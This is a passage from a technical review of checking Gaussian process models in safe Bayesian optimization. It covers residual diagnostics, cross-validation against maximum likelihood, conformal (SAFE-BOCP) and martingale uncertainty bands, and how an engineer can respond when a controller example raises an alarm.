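If the model is correct, the expected value of $D$ is the number of predictions, here 2. The two errors give $D = 20$, and a correct model would produce a value at least this large less than once in 10,000 times.

Bastos and O'Hagan found a case like this with a function of two inputs, 20 training points and 25 new points. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 new values, about as many as expected, so counting the values inside the intervals would not have revealed the problem. But the Mahalanobis distance was 70, when its expected value was 25 with a standard deviation of 12. Further checks suggested that a lengthscale was too long and that there were problems where the first input was small. After they added 30 points and refitted the model, the estimated lengthscale for the first input fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

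These checks were designed for simulations without noise. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) reports that the checks aren't always suitable when repeated runs give different results, as happens on a real machine.

### Cross-validation or maximum likelihood

Leave-one-out residuals can also be used to choose hyperparameters, which is called cross-validation. *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2013) compares this method with maximum likelihood when the kernel is wrong. Bachoc first fixed the kernel's shape and estimated only the signal variance, choosing the value at which the average squared standardized residual equals 1.

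Maximum likelihood estimates the signal variance more precisely than cross-validation when the kernel is correct. Cross-validation generally gave more accurate uncertainty when the kernel was wrong and the inputs were random or irregularly spread. On a regular grid, it did worse than maximum likelihood because it tuned the variance to predictions at the grid points, and the tuned variance didn't suit predictions between them.

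Bachoc also used a smooth test function with three inputs and 100 measurements. With a squared-exponential kernel whose lengthscale was about 60% longer than the best single value, the average squared error and the model's variance differed by a typical factor of 2.7 under maximum likelihood, but only 1.4 under cross-validation. Cross-validation could do worse than maximum likelihood when both methods also had to estimate the lengthscales. On a function with ten inputs, each with its own lengthscale, the typical factor was 4.8 for cross-validation and 2.2 for maximum likelihood. Bachoc also had to penalize very large signal variances, because cross-validation can choose lengthscales that are too long.

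Later work doesn't settle the matter. Johnson and colleagues say that, in their experience, maximum likelihood predicts better than a leave-one-out criterion.

Accurate predictions don't show that the kernel is right. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, a 2026 paper, compared kernels on a polynomial system with two state variables. Squared-exponential kernels explained about 91% of the variation in the test data, but their uncertainty bands covered only about 34% of the data. A Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ predicted less accurately but covered 74.5%, so choosing the kernel by accuracy would have given less reliable bands.

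### Good residuals before a dangerous step

Bastos and O'Hagan advise choosing check points that cover the whole region where the model will be used. A safe run can't do this, because that region includes inputs nobody has yet shown to be safe.

In the example of the controller near instability, the engineer had measured the safety margin at gains of −0.7, −0.5 and −0.3. A model with lengthscale 1 then certified a gain of 0.05, where the true margin is −5.28. The leave-one-out residuals of the three readings are −0.35, 0.40 and −0.38, which give no reason for concern and, if anything, suggest that the model is too cautious. The model predicts well between these gains and slightly beyond them. It is wrong at 0.05, but readings from the flat part of the curve don't test its prediction there.

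Leaving out the outermost reading tests extrapolation only across the gap to the next reading. In this example that gap is 0.2, which is shorter than the 0.35 step from −0.3 to 0.05.

### Recording the band before each test

A forward check tests the predictions the algorithm relied on. Before each test, the engineer records the predicted value and its standard deviation, including noise, and afterwards computes the standardized residual. If the model is correct and its hyperparameters are fixed, these residuals are independent standard Gaussian variables, even though the algorithm chose each input using earlier results. The sum of their squares is the Mahalanobis distance for the whole run.

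Suppose the engineer limits the step and tests a gain of −0.1 next. The model with lengthscale 1 predicts a reading of 2.93 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The true margin is 2.19, which is safe but 2.1 standard deviations below the prediction. This safe test provides evidence that the model may be wrong, which the three leave-one-out residuals did not. If the algorithm had tested a gain of 0.05 instead, the residual would have been about −12, but the test would have been unsafe.

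One residual of −2.1 is weak evidence, since a correct model gives a residual at least that large in either direction about 3% of the time. More tests help, but a short run of successes proves little. If each test has the same independent chance $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, $n$ tests without a violation therefore rule out only rates above

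$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 20 independent tests without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 tests without a violation, about ten times as many tests as in the quadrotor experiment of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

Forward checks detect large errors more reliably than small ones. If the model's standard deviation is half what it should be, the chance that 20 readings all fall within two of the model's standard deviations is about one in 2,000. If it is only 20% too small, that chance is 10%. A single reading outside that range isn't conclusive, because a correct model produces at least one in 61% of runs of 20 readings. A test based on the sum of squared residuals uses more of the information, but with a 5% false alarm rate it would still detect the 20% error less than half the time.

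The calculation also assumes that the violation rate stays the same. Twenty good results on the flat part of a cost curve provide almost no evidence about the first test on the steep part.

### Adjusting the scaling factor after violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) adjusts the band during the run without assuming that the kernel is right. Conformal prediction methods use a model's past errors to set the width of its intervals. The paper's algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, is designed to keep the share of unsafe tests in a run of $T$ tests at or below a target $\alpha$.

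It keeps a running score $\Delta_t$. After each test, $e_t$ is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha'), \qquad \beta_t = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1 + \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_t)}{2}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and clip replaces scores below 0 with 0 and scores above 1 with 1. The internal target $\alpha'$ is somewhat stricter than $\alpha$:

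$$\alpha' = \frac{T\alpha - 1 - (1 - \Delta_1)/\eta}{T-1}.$$

A safe test lowers the score and narrows the band, while an unsafe test widens it. When the score reaches 1, $\beta$ becomes infinite and only the original seed remains in the safe set. The seed is assumed to be safe, so no further violation can occur until the score falls below 1 again. The proof relies on this fallback and needs no further assumptions about the kernel, the lengthscale or the function.

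For 20 tests, a target of 10% and $\eta = 2$, a starting score of 0.95 gives $\beta = 1.96$. $\beta$ falls to 0.58 after five safe tests and to 0 after ten, when the algorithm certifies every input whose predicted value is above the threshold. A single unsafe test at any point confines the algorithm to the seed for the rest of the run. Each safe test makes the algorithm less cautious, so a run that starts in a calm region may reach a steep drop with no margin left.

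Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every target above zero, but the proof holds only if $\alpha'$ is positive, which requires $T\alpha > 1$. With 20 tests, the target must therefore be above 5%. A 1% target over 20 tests would allow no violations, and a method that learns from violations can't guarantee that.

One test of SAFE-BOCP used a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 2.7 instead of the correct 0.9. The target was a violation rate of at most 30% over 50 noise-free tests. SAFE-BOCP stayed below 30% throughout, while SafeOpt, using the norm bound for the correct kernel, exceeded it for a large part of the run. SAFE-BOCP also reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

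With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations in runs of 20 tests and reached about 83% of the optimum. SAFE-BOCP, the conformal method, reached 84.5%, but its target allowed 10% of the tests to be unsafe. It is therefore most useful when the kernel is in doubt and violations are tolerable. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to film recommendations, where an unsafe choice was a film the user rated below 4 out of 5. A target of 30% over 50 tests permits 15 failures, which would be unacceptable for an aircraft.

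When the readings are noisy, an unsafe test can look safe, so the noisy version counts a test as safe only if its reading exceeds the threshold by a margin. For Gaussian noise, 25 tests and 90% confidence, the margin is about 2.6 noise standard deviations. The user must know an upper limit on how often large noise occurs, or estimate one from noise samples.

### Newer conformal methods

Many conformal methods assume the data are exchangeable, meaning equally probable in any order. Safe exploration breaks this assumption because each input depends on earlier readings and the tests move outward over time. The conformal method in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* makes this assumption, and its guarantee holds on average over inputs. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that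 data from dynamical systems easily violate exchangeability, so it updates its interval widths as new errors arrive.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the approach of Zhang and colleagues to cases where nobody can observe a violation directly. In a clinical trial, for example, a new treatment might count as unsafe if the patient would have done much better under standard care. The algorithm uses data from earlier patients to compute an upper limit on that unseen outcome, then compares the patient's actual outcome with the limit. The unseen outcome can exceed the limit with a small probability that the user chooses, so the algorithm compensates by aiming for a lower violation rate. If the patient population changes, the weights on the earlier data must change too.

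### Martingale bands

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, construct a band that remains valid in every round even if the GP prior is wrong. For any candidate function $f$, they compute

$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathrm{GP}}\left[\frac{p(y_t \mid g)}{p(y_t \mid f)}\right],$$

which compares how well functions drawn from the prior explain the data, on average, with how well $f$ does. For the true function, this ratio starts at 1 and is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The set of functions whose ratio is below 20 therefore contains the true function in all rounds with probability at least 95%, even when the algorithm chooses its inputs adaptively.

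The band widens when the data conflict with the prior. Suppose the prior at one input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. After a reading near 1, the band extends about 3.4 posterior standard deviations on each side. After a reading near 5, which is very unlikely under the prior, it extends about 6.

This protection doesn't automatically extend to untested inputs. The ratio depends only on a function's values at the measured inputs, so two functions that agree there have the same ratio, however much they differ elsewhere. Neiswanger and Ramdas therefore require the user to restrict the set of functions, for example with a norm bound or a slope limit. In safe exploration, the user still has to make the hard decision of how far to extrapolate.

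In the simulation, the true function came from a GP with lengthscale 1, but the model used lengthscale 3. The ordinary 95% band was already badly wrong after three readings and was still wrong after several dozen. The martingale band was very wide at first and narrowed with more data. Its computation replaced the explicit restriction with a numerical adjustment that partly trusts the prior. The guarantee for arbitrary prior errors is derived without that adjustment, so it doesn't strictly cover the band in the simulation.

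The noise model must also be right. When the real noise was twice as large as assumed, the martingale band began to fail. Raising the ratio to the power 0.75 widens the band and gave promising results, but the theorem doesn't extend to a wrong noise model.

### What to do after an alarm

The mildest response to a suspicious residual is to pause. In the controller example, the gain of −0.1 was safe, so the engineer can repeat that test to check whether the low reading was noise. Avery and colleagues' algorithm pauses when it detects a sudden change in the population, recalculates its weights and then resumes.

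Adding the new reading to the same model isn't enough. With lengthscale 1, the model predicts a margin of 1.29 at a gain of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.22. With $\beta = 2$, the lower bound is 0.85, so the model still certifies this unsafe gain. To reject it by widening the band alone, the engineer would have to raise $\beta$ to about 5.8.

Shortening the lengthscale to 0.4 lowers the bound to −0.28, so the model no longer certifies that gain. The engineer has to make this change deliberately, because the likelihood of the four readings is almost four times as high with lengthscale 1 as with 0.4, and software choosing between the two by likelihood would keep 1. Even with lengthscale 0.4, the model rejects the gain only narrowly, and the true margin is about ten standard deviations below the prediction.

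The most cautious response to a GP alarm is to shrink the safe set to the seed and the inputs whose readings were clearly above the threshold. In SafeOpt, the engineer must also discard the stored lower bounds, because a new lengthscale wouldn't correct them. LoSBO, designed by Fiedler and colleagues, doesn't need this reset because a slope limit and a noise limit determine its safe set.
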